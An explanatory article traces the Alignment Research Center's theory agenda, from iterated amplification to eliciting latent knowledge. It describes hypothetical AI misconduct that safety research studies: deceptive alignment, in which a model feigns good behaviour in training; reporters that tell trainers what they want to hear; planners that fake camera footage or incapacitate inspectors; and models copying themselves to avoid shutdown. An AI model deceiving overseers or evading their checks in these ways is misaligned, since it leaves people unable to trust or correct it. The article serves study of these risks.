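# The Alignment Research Center's theory research, from iterated amplification to latent knowledge to heuristic explanations

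## What ARC set out to solve and how it works

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that does mostly mathematical research on AI safety. It looks for training methods that would make AI systems do what people want, even when the systems are far more capable than their supervisors. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded it in 2021. While much of the field has since turned to experiments on existing models, ARC went further into theory. By 2026 its researchers were spending most of their effort on predicting a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it, though it is still unclear whether this was a good use of their talent.

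### Why good behaviour in training is weak evidence

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, and the largest models have trillions of them. Training usually starts from random weights. The developer runs the network on an example and computes the loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. The developer then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This procedure, called gradient descent, is repeated over an enormous number of examples. A language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text, and later rounds of training reward it for answers that human raters or automatic graders rate highly.

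Nobody writes the algorithm that a neural network ends up with. Training scores the network's outputs only on the inputs the developer used, so two networks that compute quite different things get the same loss if their outputs agree on those inputs. For example, a network that always answers questions truthfully would give the same answers on the training set as one that answers truthfully only when a question resembles its training data.

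Random tests can measure an average, such as how often a model gets its sums right, but they are poor at ruling out rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, a hundred random tests will miss it 99.99% of the time, and even a million tests will miss it about 37% of the time. The inputs a model receives after release may also differ from anything the developer could sample. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's agenda, takes a stricter position than ordinary statistics would. It says that a low loss on 100 random inputs doesn't justify assuming a low average loss, because gradient descent has strongly optimised the weights to look good to people, "and quite possibly to fool us".

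That last possibility is called deceptive alignment (some researchers say "scheming"). A model behaves well in training because good behaviour serves, for now, some other aim. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (October 2024), Jacob Hilton describes a system that reasons internally about its training objective and stops cooperating when it detects clues that it has left the training environment. Suppose a model has picked up some long-term aim and can recognise when it is being trained. Its best move is to give the trainers what they want, because otherwise they will alter its weights or decline to release it. So it scores very well, and training reinforces whatever produced the score. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) adds that more training might then make such a model smarter without correcting its aims. Christiano argues that developers have only crude control over how models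 generalise, and that training which scores only behaviour cannot penalise a model for motives that produce the right behaviour. Christiano does not predict that this scenario will happen.

### Intent alignment and its price

ARC's goal is intent alignment, which means building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. The definition goes back to Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). It depends on what the system is trying to do, so an assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly believes its operator wants them is still aligned, whereas a system that understands its operator's wishes perfectly but works around them is not.

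Under this definition, an intent-aligned system can still be incompetent, get its facts wrong or make moral errors, and its operator can want terrible things. Christiano kept the definition narrow because he thought many of the excluded problems were less urgent and would probably need quite different techniques.

The alignment tax is the extra computing power, human labour or time needed to build an aligned system instead of an unaligned one of equal ability. If the tax is large, developers who skip alignment get ahead of those who don't, and the safe method protects very few people. ARC therefore considers a method a failure if the tax is too high for anyone to use it. In *My research methodology* (2021), the fullest statement of how ARC set out to work, Christiano rejects any proposal if someone can tell a story in which it turns out either uncompetitive or "egregiously misaligned", his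 term for an AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. Theory might show that the tax is bounded, but it still matters a great deal whether aligned training costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as unaligned training, and Christiano expected that only experiments could settle the number.

ARC wants a training method that keeps working as models grow and costs about as much as the unsafe alternative. More unusually, it also requires that nobody can tell a plausible story of how the method would fail.

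### The builder-breaker method

ARC judges a training strategy by whether anyone can describe a plausible situation in which it would fail, whereas most engineers ask whether a method works on the systems they have. In ARC's builder-breaker method, a builder proposes a strategy, a breaker describes a plausible case in which it fails, and the builder repairs the strategy or starts again. One person can play both parts, as Christiano did in 2021. When a strategy's success depends on an unknown fact, such as how advanced networks will generalise, ARC assumes the unhelpful answer instead of extrapolating from today's models.

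Christiano's first worked example is training on human feedback. The builder proposes an AI that watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after any action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI searches for plans whose videos would rate highly. The breaker replies that the predictive model may understand the world much better than the raters do. Some plans would gather resources in ways no rater could notice and use them to feed the cameras a convincing fake. The search selects such a plan because the fake can look better than any real outcome. Christiano thought this kind of failure was pretty likely eventually, but the builder would have to revise the proposal even if it were unlikely, because the story contradicted nothing known about the world. ARC's report on latent knowledge, later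 that year, built its central thought experiment around the same camera trick.

Breakers also make mistakes. Another of Christiano's examples concerns imitative generalisation, a proposal to search for models of the world that a person can understand, in place of the opaque ones that gradient descent finds. The breaker imagined an AI that represents everything as atoms and reads its predictions directly from the simulated atoms. A human-readable version of that model would never need to mention the things people care about, such as whether someone has hacked the camera. This counterexample failed because no computer can run an atom-by-atom simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But the proposal still fails, because an AI that thinks in concepts merely lower-level than ours, or alien to us, causes the same problem without the impossible simulation.

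Much of the work consists of adding detail to failure stories and algorithms. A more detailed failure story can reveal a contradiction, or an assumption about the world that would rule the story out, and a more detailed algorithm is easier to find flaws in. If a precise algorithm holds up, the next step is to build and test it. If every algorithm fails, the failure stories may combine into a general account of why alignment is so hard, which Christiano counted as a second way to succeed.

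Christiano set the bar this high partly because he thought it made the work faster. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice, and researchers can use extreme toy cases because the algorithm has to handle those too. A method that survives a very wide range of imagined failures is also more likely to work on future systems that nobody can yet test. He put the chance of finding a strategy that seems to work at 25–50%, and guessed there was perhaps an even chance that there would be no big theoretical insight and only empirical work would matter. He wanted theory and experiment to proceed in parallel, and expected applied work to eventually outweigh theory by orders of magnitude, even if the theory went well.

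One reader of the post asked how the method differed from ordinary paranoia, and proposed a scale of strictness that ran from accepting any story about why a scheme works, through checking that failure is not the most likely outcome, to requiring that failure be physically impossible. Christiano placed the method towards the strict end and saw no need for a sharp line, since he expected the remaining failure stories to become more and more far-fetched over time. The method is looser than worst-case analysis in computer science, where the worst case might be a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, because nobody can specify a story about the world as completely as a graph. Christiano's precedent was early cryptography, which began with informal stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security.

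The other dispute was over whether the task is possible. Christiano based his optimism on a feeling that an AI searching for ingenious ways to kill its makers must be the result of an avoidable mistake. He compared it to opening a compressed file that then installs software to log your keystrokes. Careless code allows this, but good code should prevent it whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. A commenter objected that programmers know how to write that good code, whereas nobody could even outline a training method that reliably avoids egregious misalignment. The objection seems right as far as it goes. The analogy is very little evidence that a worst-case solution exists, though it does explain why someone would look for one.

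ARC acknowledges that its method "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". For example, if every network trained by gradient descent stored its beliefs in one easily found place, a technique that relied on this would work on every real model. ARC would still reject it, because a breaker can imagine a network built differently. Christiano replied to the related complaint that the networks in the failure stories are unrealistically simple. He argued that a technique that fails on simple reasoning will probably fail on complicated reasoning too, and said he knew of no scheme that needed the complexity in order to work. This supports using toy cases to reject ideas, but it doesn't help recover a good idea that ARC rejected for failing in a hypothetical world unlike ours. ARC also runs some experiments, mostly to suggest and probe theoretical ideas.

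### The organisation

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 until the end of January 2021 and contributed early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. He announced ARC on 26 April 2021, when he was its only researcher. In his *AMA* (2021), a question-and-answer session that month, he said he left OpenAI largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work.

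Alongside its theory research, ARC for a while housed a team that tested what existing models could do. Beth Barnes, who had come from OpenAI, started it in 2022. In early 2023 the team tested whether versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves and become hard to shut down, and concluded that they did not appear able to. The team, ARC Evals, became the independent non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in December 2023 and is now much better known than ARC, which continued its theory research.

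In April 2024, Christiano became Head of AI Safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models for abilities relevant to national security. Jacob Hilton led ARC as executive director before Christiano's return. According to MATS's profile *Jacob Hilton*, he has a doctorate in set theory and previously worked at OpenAI on human feedback and interpretability.

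On 4 August 2026 Christiano announced his return as executive director because he thought the safety community undervalued this kind of research, and Hilton became vice-president of research. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board. He has also remained a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that succeeded the Safety Institute, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. After his return, the Alignment Research Center's staff page listed five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Hilton.

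ARC has changed direction several times with this small staff. The main stages, most of them dated from the index of posts in LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, are these:

- 2015 to 2021: iterated amplification, Christiano's earlier plan, in which a model learns to imitate a person helped by copies of the current model, and the cycle repeats with the improved one.
- December 2021: a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the facts a model uses in its internal computation but does not necessarily report.
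- Early 2022: a public prize for solutions to that problem.
- November 2022: a paper on heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate where a proof is out of reach.
- Late 2022 onwards: mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look normal but arise for a different reason than in training.
- 2023 to early 2025: attempts to say mathematically what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour.
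- Autumn 2024: low probability estimation, for outputs too rare to turn up in random samples.
- 2025: detailed published objections to the agenda, and the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that estimates deduced from a network's weights can do at least as well as random sampling at the same cost.
- 2026: algorithms that beat sampling on networks with random weights, and an open contest to improve on them.

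## 2015 to 2021: iterated amplification and why it was not enough

Iterated amplification is a way to train an AI system on questions that no person can answer or even grade. Christiano began working on it in about 2015, while he was a doctoral student in learning theory (he finished in 2017; Filan, 2021), and developed it further at OpenAI. In 2020 he found a gap in it that led to ARC's first research problem.

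People can grade a short summary fairly well, but a design for a city's transit system is much harder to grade, partly because its costs and benefits take years to appear. If a developer rewards a model for designs that look good to people, the model will learn to produce designs that look good, whether or not they are. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a summary of Christiano's scheme, Ajeya Cotra describes a trade-off between two kinds of training. Training a model to copy human decisions is relatively safe, but the model does no better than humans. If the model is instead rewarded for results, it can find strategies nobody would have thought of, but the reward only approximates what people want, and the strategy that maximises it could be disastrous. Christiano wanted to get far beyond human ability using only the safer kind of training.

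### How the cycle works

The scheme relies on people being able to do more with assistants than alone. A person takes a hard question and splits it into easier ones. Copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. This team is slower and more expensive than a single copy of the model, but its answers are better, so the developer trains a new model to give the team's final answers directly. The new model becomes the assistant, and the cycle repeats. Cotra calls the teamwork "amplification" and the training "distillation".

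DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in much the same way. Its network suggested moves, a search procedure ran the network many times to find better moves, and the network then learned to predict what the search would choose. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and there is no comparable test of whether a transit plan is good. In amplification, the goal comes only from how the person splits questions and weighs the answers.

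For example, suppose a building has eight rooms, each with a one-way door into another. The door in room 1 leads to room 4, and from there the doors lead to 7, 2, 8, 3 and back to 1. Rooms 5 and 6 lead to each other. If someone starts in room 1 and goes through five doors, where do they end up? The person answering can look up where any single door leads, but can take only three steps per question.

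In the first round the model is untrained, so the person ignores it. The person cannot work out where a path through five doors leads, but can answer questions about two or three doors. For example, a path through two doors from room 1 leads to room 4 and then room 7. The developer trains the model on many such answers until it can produce them immediately.

In the second round, the person asks the model which room is two doors on from room 1, and it answers 7. The person then asks which room is two doors on from room 7, and it answers 8. The person looks up the door in room 8 and gets the final answer, room 3. The developer trains the model on the team's answers for four to seven doors, after which it can answer "room 3" without help. Each further round roughly doubles the number of doors the model can handle. After five rounds it can handle 63, although the person never took more than three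 steps on any question.

### The ideal limit

In January 2016 Christiano named the ideal version of this process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". He imagined a man called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. The imitated Hugh can therefore consult other imitated Hughs, who can do the same, forming an endless tree in which each works on a small part of another Hugh's question. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise definition available of what a person would conclude with unlimited time to think, although he said it had plenty of problems.

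Real training would reach only a finite part of the tree. If the person has two assistants that start out useless, the model imitates one person after the first round, a team of three after the second, and a team of 1,023 after the tenth. Twenty rounds would give a team of more than a million. Nobody has to assemble these teams, because each round needs only one level of splitting and the model stands in for everything below it.

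Cotra sets out the conditions for the result to be both capable and safe. The model must not acquire aims that the team lacks, either from being trained to imitate the team or from the division of labour among the copies. Some people must also be able to keep getting better without limit as their assistants improve. The finished system would be an ordinary model that costs about as much to run as any other, which would keep one part of the alignment tax low. Cotra leaves open how much the training would cost.

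Christiano was unsure about several of these points, including whether a learned version of HCH would be as capable as the learning algorithm behind it. It could not be more capable. He also saw a conflict between safety and usefulness inside the tree. If Hugh is very cautious about what he asks and which answers he trusts, the system is more likely to reflect his wishes but will get less done.

### The 2018 experiments

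The model learns from answers it helped to produce, so its mistakes could get into its own training data, and there is no answer key to correct them. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested whether a model could learn anything at all this way.

A short hand-written program, the decomposer, took the place of the person. It could split each question into subquestions but had no access to the whole problem. It sent the current model a series of subquestions and produced a final answer. A second network learned to predict the decomposer's choices, so the decomposer itself was needed much less often. This imitation decomposer worked with copies of the model to answer many new questions, and the model learned to give the final answers directly. All of these steps ran at the same time instead of in separate rounds, so the model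 was always learning from a combined system slightly better than the model alone.

There were five tasks. The walk through the rooms is a small version of the first.

| Task | What the model had to find | How the decomposer split it | Queries to the decomposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after as many as 63 moves | Two walks of half the length, plus one move if the number is odd | 7,000 |
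| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined by other variables | Look up the definition, then ask for the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label on the group that contains a point | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
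| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

The problems grew from size 8 to size 64 as the model improved. For comparison, Christiano and his colleagues also trained networks in the ordinary way, by giving them the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with only modestly more training steps than ordinary training, but it needed about twice as much computation per question because the system had to work out its own training targets.

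The methods differed most in how much outside help they needed. Ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification used only basic facts that the decomposer could look up (such as where one door leads) and between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, without an answer key. Errors accumulated a little, but training still worked. The model was always slightly less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team was slightly less accurate on long problems than the model was on shorter ones, because a long problem needs several correct subanswers.

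The trained model also does not have to split problems into pieces. It answers in one pass and may use a completely different method from the decomposer's. This matters for the alignment tax, because solving a problem in pieces is often much less efficient than thinking about it as a whole.

The experiments are good evidence that the loop can be stable. They provide very little evidence about whether people could do the splitting, because the decomposer was a program and the tasks were ones that a program can split perfectly. The saving in labelled examples would also shrink on real tasks, since imitating how a person splits up a question about transit policy might require a good language model and a lot more data. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged both points but argued that real problems would probably split well enough anyway. The copies need not work together efficiently, since the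 model can learn from a team of ten copies even if the team does only 10% better than one copy. Human organisations also outperform individuals despite office politics, which the copies would not have.

### Tests with people

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can do difficult thinking in small, self-contained pieces, even if nobody sees the whole. Ought, a non-profit that set out to test this, ran one of its more careful experiments on film reviews (Ought, 2020). An expert read a full review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every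 step passed.

Judges who saw no argument performed at chance. Ought had 49 usable arguments and chose its cut-offs after seeing the data, aiming to keep false claims out. With these cut-offs, accuracy was 55% for bare claims, 65% for claims with quotations and 69% for claims with both subclaims and quotations. At its best setting, the deepest version accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. The method did catch bad arguments, but the result depended heavily on the cut-offs. Judges disagreed so much about individual steps that other reasonable cut-offs lowered the accuracy to 59% or 55%. Ought also could not tell whether the extra level of subclaims had helped, which matters because amplification depends on depth being useful.

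In one failure, the false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which Ebert meant immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could see this, since one of the characters was a college graduate, but the evidence was spread over several paragraphs and no short quotation could convey it. Judges also overlooked missing evidence, because the other side could reply only with quotations, which can't show that something is absent. Ought expected larger trees and written rebuttals to help but had not tried them.

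*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020) describes another experiment, in which people took short turns on a mathematical programming problem and left notes for whoever came next. One participant found that this worked when a problem had an obvious separate part, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which someone could do without understanding the rest. In general the groups struggled, and the organisers did not find the experiment very informative because they could not tell why.

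These small experiments with untrained volunteers and paid strangers neither confirm nor rule out factored cognition. Christiano moved on for a different reason, which would apply even if people were excellent at dividing up problems.

### Knowledge that no tree of people would reach

A tree of people can use what its members already know, can look up or can work out in explicit steps. But gradient descent may produce knowledge that has no justification except that it has worked so far. Human intuition is a bit like this. Someone who feels that a colleague dislikes them, or that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, often can't say much more than that such feelings have usually been right.

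In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020), Alex Flint illustrates the problem by imagining a society that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Its astronomers train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions. The network predicts the planets' motion very accurately, but the astronomers still have no theory of gravity. A large enough tree of people could reproduce the training by hand, each doing a little of the arithmetic, but they would end up with the same unexplained numbers.

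In 2020 Christiano called knowledge of this kind inaccessible information. He counted information as accessible if people can check it using other things they can already find out, or if it comes automatically with something they can check, as when the simplest model that predicts tomorrow's weather also predicts next week's. Everything else is inaccessible. A developer can check a prediction of what Alice will say, but not an account of what she is thinking, even if the model relies on a detailed picture of her thoughts. It is also harder to check how much money someone really has than what their bank statement says.

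A natural response is to train the model to answer these questions anyway, rewarding plausible and consistent answers. Christiano objects that a model could do well without ever reporting what it knows. Because the reward depends on the trainer's reaction, the model can learn to predict which answer would most please the trainer and give that one. Once the model understands its trainers well enough, this policy scores at least as well as honesty, and it may be simpler to learn because the model doesn't have to translate its internal picture into words. ARC later called a model that answers this way a human simulator.

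Christiano thought the missing knowledge would often be decisive. He asked readers to imagine a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on a few easily measured numbers. The company would soon have unmaintainable code, angry customers and no research, because it would sacrifice everything it did not measure. People who rely on amplified human reasoning could lose in the same way to AI systems that use everything they know. The competition also favors dangerous systems, which need only some long-term goal, even a simple one such as accumulating resources. To build a system that helps people flourish, developers need access to one particular and very complicated quantity.

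With amplification, some of what an ordinary model knows would therefore never appear in the team's answers, so the next model would not learn it. Christiano concluded that amplification was unlikely to be a complete solution on its own. He thought the same of debate, a related proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. In 2020 he still considered amplification the best concrete strategy to scale up, and he admitted that his argument was informal and might be flawed. He was also unsure how soon the problem would become serious. That depends on how much valuable knowledge resists explanation, which nobody had measured. Under the builder-breaker method, though, a plausible failure story is enough reason for the builder to look for a better proposal.

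### The attempted repair

About a month later Christiano proposed a repair he called "learning the prior". A prior is a judgement of how plausible something is before seeing the evidence. Neural networks in effect have one too, but when several functions fit the data equally well, the one a network learns may depend on something like the size of the weights, which has little to do with what a sensible person would believe. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Christiano's complaint that networks use the "wrong universal prior". He wanted to use the human prior instead.

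Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, named it imitative generalisation. In the main example from her *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), every husky in a set of labelled dog photographs is standing on snow, but some of the huskies in the new photographs are on grass. A network might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that any picture with a lot of white at the bottom shows a husky. The two rules do equally well on the labelled photographs, but the second fails when a husky is on grass.

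Imitative generalisation looks for a body of claims, z, that people can read. Here z is a set of written instructions for recognising breeds. The best z is the one that maximises prior(z) × likelihood(data given z). With logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, the quantity to maximise is

log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the labelled photographs, x is a photograph and y is its label. People supply both parts. They judge how plausible the instructions are, and how likely each label would be if the instructions were true. Suppose they find the wolf-like rule a thousand times as plausible as the white-pixel rule. The photographs favour neither, so the wolf-like rule wins by a thousand to one. People then use it to label a sample of the new photographs, including the huskies on grass, and a network learns to label the rest as they would.

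Networks also replace people during the search, since nobody could judge every candidate z by hand. But the networks only have to imitate people, and their training cases are drawn at random from the same collection as the cases they will later handle. Machine learning works best under that condition. The generalization from snow to grass comes from human judgement. One reader objected that this does not prevent very rare catastrophic answers. Christiano agreed, and said he was only trying to reduce the generalization problem to the problem of rare catastrophes, which would need its own solution.

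The scheme is attractive for dogs, which people already understand. For anything harder, a suitable z is difficult to find. Gradient descent does not work directly on a long text, because words, unlike weights, cannot be changed by small amounts. The text might also be too long for anyone to read or even store. Christiano imagined a z of trillions of words, so another model would have to generate passages on request, and people would use amplification or debate to consult them. This makes the prior harder to judge, because a theory's plausibility depends on how its parts fit together, and people cannot simply rate each page and add up the scores.

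Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes's example is a blind person who has to label photographs from written instructions alone. The instructions would have to explain, pixel by pixel, how to find an edge and then how to recognise an ear. People might face a similar problem with protein folding. She therefore considered letting z be a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A person could then run the network without following every calculation. But a false note can fit the data as well as a true one, because calling the snow detector a husky detector doesn't change the labels on the training photographs. People could catch the error only by noticing that the structure makes no sense, for example because the supposed husky detector takes no input from ear or fur detectors. Barnes did not know whether any set of notes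 would let a person understand a large network well enough to do this.

Christiano later came to think that a z good enough to compete with an ordinary network would have to look a lot like the network's weights. That largely undid the repair, because people cannot judge the plausibility of a mass of numbers by reading it. They would again have a model containing knowledge they could not extract. ARC took up that problem directly in 2021 by asking how to train a reporter, the part of a model that answers questions about the knowledge in the rest of it.

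### Amplification in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers continued to work on amplification. It now belongs to a field called scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise work they could not check unaided. Much of the theory concerns debate, which Christiano proposed with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei in 2018. Debate splits up questions as amplification does, but the debaters choose which part of the argument to examine, so the judge only has to settle one small dispute.

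Splitting can also help a dishonest system. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many subclaims that neither debater can find an error, and the honest one loses despite knowing that there is one somewhere. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Barnes saw it happen in experiments in 2020 without anyone designing it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem with a protocol in which the opponent only has to put a probability on each subclaim, not find the error. To win, the first debater has to point to a particular probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side knows where the error is, the opponent can give low probabilities to many of the subclaims, and the first debater can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

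The proof shows that an honest opponent wins on average against a false argument, without using much more computation than the dishonest side. But true arguments also lose if slight shifts in the probabilities of their steps would change the conclusion. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, which had defined this sensitivity incorrectly in an earlier version.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should make learning central, whereas they have usually asked which answers a judge could certify if the debaters were powerful enough. Christiano's worry in 2020 was also about learning, since amplification misses the knowledge a model picks up from data without any argument for it.

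The experiments have given modest gains. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's score, an average of how well it identifies right answers and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just repeating them, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule. As with Ought's film reviews, there was no clear benefit from going deeper, since further rounds of argument gave no measurable improvement over a single critique.

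In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a closer descendant of amplification on people. The roles are partly reversed, since the AI model splits the task, answers the parts it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person. On 3,957 questions about such things as unsafe plans and deceptive answers, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time unaided and 64.5% with this help. But on questions that the model got wrong, where an overseer is most needed, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one set of questions the model had filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, but the result is a bad sign for a method whose safety depends on the person's judgement.

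Imitative generalisation also has a modern relative. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026) describes a way to improve a language model without changing its weights. Another model looks at its answers and their scores and rewrites its standing instructions, and the process keeps whichever version scores best. Anything the system learns therefore has to appear in the instructions, usually in plain English, just as it was supposed to appear in z, a resemblance that a reader of the paper pointed out. A person can read the instructions and delete any trick for cheating the scoring. According to the abstract on MATS's site, this improved the model's behaviour while keeping its legitimate gains. To match some of the performance of ordinary training, the researchers used a teacher model that had itself learned through its weights. They also looked for ways to shorten the instructions,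 because unhelpful material had made them harder to understand.

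## December 2021: the report on eliciting latent knowledge

Imitative generalisation had left Christiano with the prospect of a model whose useful knowledge was in a form nobody could read. ARC's first big project was to extract that knowledge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report facts that it uses in its calculations but its supervisors cannot see. They worked through nine training methods and for each described a plausible case in which it would fail.

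### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has a camera and a huge number of devices for stopping thieves. The devices work in combinations too complicated for the owner to control, so an AI system operates them. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show next. As in Christiano's earlier example of training on human feedback, a planner then searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

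Some of these action sequences stop the thief. Others leave a fake on the pedestal, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after it is gone. The planner rates both kinds of plan equally if the footage looks the same.

The owner could install more cameras, but a good enough planner might find a way around those too. ARC also disliked requiring the owner to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself. Sending an inspector doesn't solve the problem, because in the worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself. Developers could refuse to build AI systems that choose plans nobody understands, but if such systems are very effective, somebody will probably build them anyway.

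ARC's approach relies on the predictor getting the footage right. It can only forecast what a hacked camera will show if its calculation somehow takes the hacking into account, so the missing fact is somewhere inside the model. That fact is an ordinary one. An honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would be enough for the owner to reject the plan, even without understanding how the trick works.

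### Two reporters with the same score

To get that answer, ARC adds a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in plain language. The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions that people can answer confidently. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything it does, and any tampering it attempts is clumsy enough to spot. The developer rewards the reporter for agreeing with people about these easy cases, and hopes that it will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow. ARC considered this hope reasonable because the predictor has already worked out what is happening, and putting that into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

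To look for a failure, they had to assume something about how the predictor works, so they supposed that it uses a Bayes net. This is a diagram of uncertain facts with arrows showing which facts depend on which, and a rule for how likely each fact is given the ones it depends on. Once some of the facts are known, the net gives probabilities for the others. The predictor takes the early footage and the actions as known, works out the probable state of everything else, and from that predicts the later footage. The people who label the training examples also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs contains different facts.

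For example, a person's net might have a single entry for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has an entry for every point in space (x, y, z), recording what is there. To translate, the reporter searches the points until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the person's values covers those coordinates. It does the same for every other fact the question depends on. ARC calls a reporter that works this way the direct translator.

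The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage, including the footage the predictor forecasts, to work out what a person who saw them would believe. If the forecast shows a diamond on the pedestal and nothing looks suspicious, the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

Both reporters give the same answers on the training examples, because the developer chose cases that people judge correctly. They therefore have the same loss, and nobody knows which of them gradient descent would find. Their answers differ only later, when the planner discovers a trick that people cannot see. The direct translator then reports the theft, but the human simulator does not, so the planner can again fool the owner if training produced the human simulator.

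Any mistake in the labels favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake and gets a better score for it. ARC mostly set this problem aside. It expected that developers could reduce the damage by penalising an answer only when people are confident that a different one is better, by having an AI critic point out what the labellers might have missed, and by rechecking the few examples that influence the reporter most. These methods don't help to choose between the reporters when the labels are perfect.

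*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) later turned this observation into a theorem. In one example, a model learns from an engineer's labels to say whether a piece of code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict what the engineer would say, which will be wrong when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to find. The paper proves that if the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong on other cases, a training method that treats all equally capable systems alike may produce a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and the model can learn to predict them, every fully capable system will be dishonest.

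The theorem shows that the risk exists but not how large it is. It also assumes that people and the AI divide the world into the same facts, which removes what ARC came to see as a central difficulty. It does not rule out methods that examine both a reporter's answers and how it computes them. ARC had reached the same view informally in 2021, and about half of its proposals were of that kind.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that real networks are much messier than a Bayes net. But under the builder-breaker method, a counterexample only requires that a predictor might reason like a Bayes net about some parts of the world some of the time. The messiness might also only delay failure. A method that fails on a clean Bayes net with a billion parameters might work on realistic models until they reach a trillion.

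ARC held the breaker to one strict rule, that the reporter's answer must be clearly wrong and the model must know the right one. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a fair test, but a thief replacing its atoms one at a time over many years is not, because people could argue about whether the diamond had gone. This rule let ARC proceed without a definition of "knowledge", which it did not have.

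### Better training data

The human simulator imitates someone who watches the footage, so one remedy is to take labels from someone who knows more than the footage shows. A trusted person could operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks for weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and decides that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

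But the operator is still human, and a reporter could simulate an extremely thorough person who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter would miss the operator's trick only if the predictor had missed it too, in which case the direct translator would also be wrong, so no training example distinguishes the two reporters. Later the AI might find an attack that relies on something no person knows, such as an innocent-looking pattern of memory use that corrupts the camera's data through an unfamiliar property of transistors. The simulated person would miss this attack, however thorough, because they wouldn't know about the effect.

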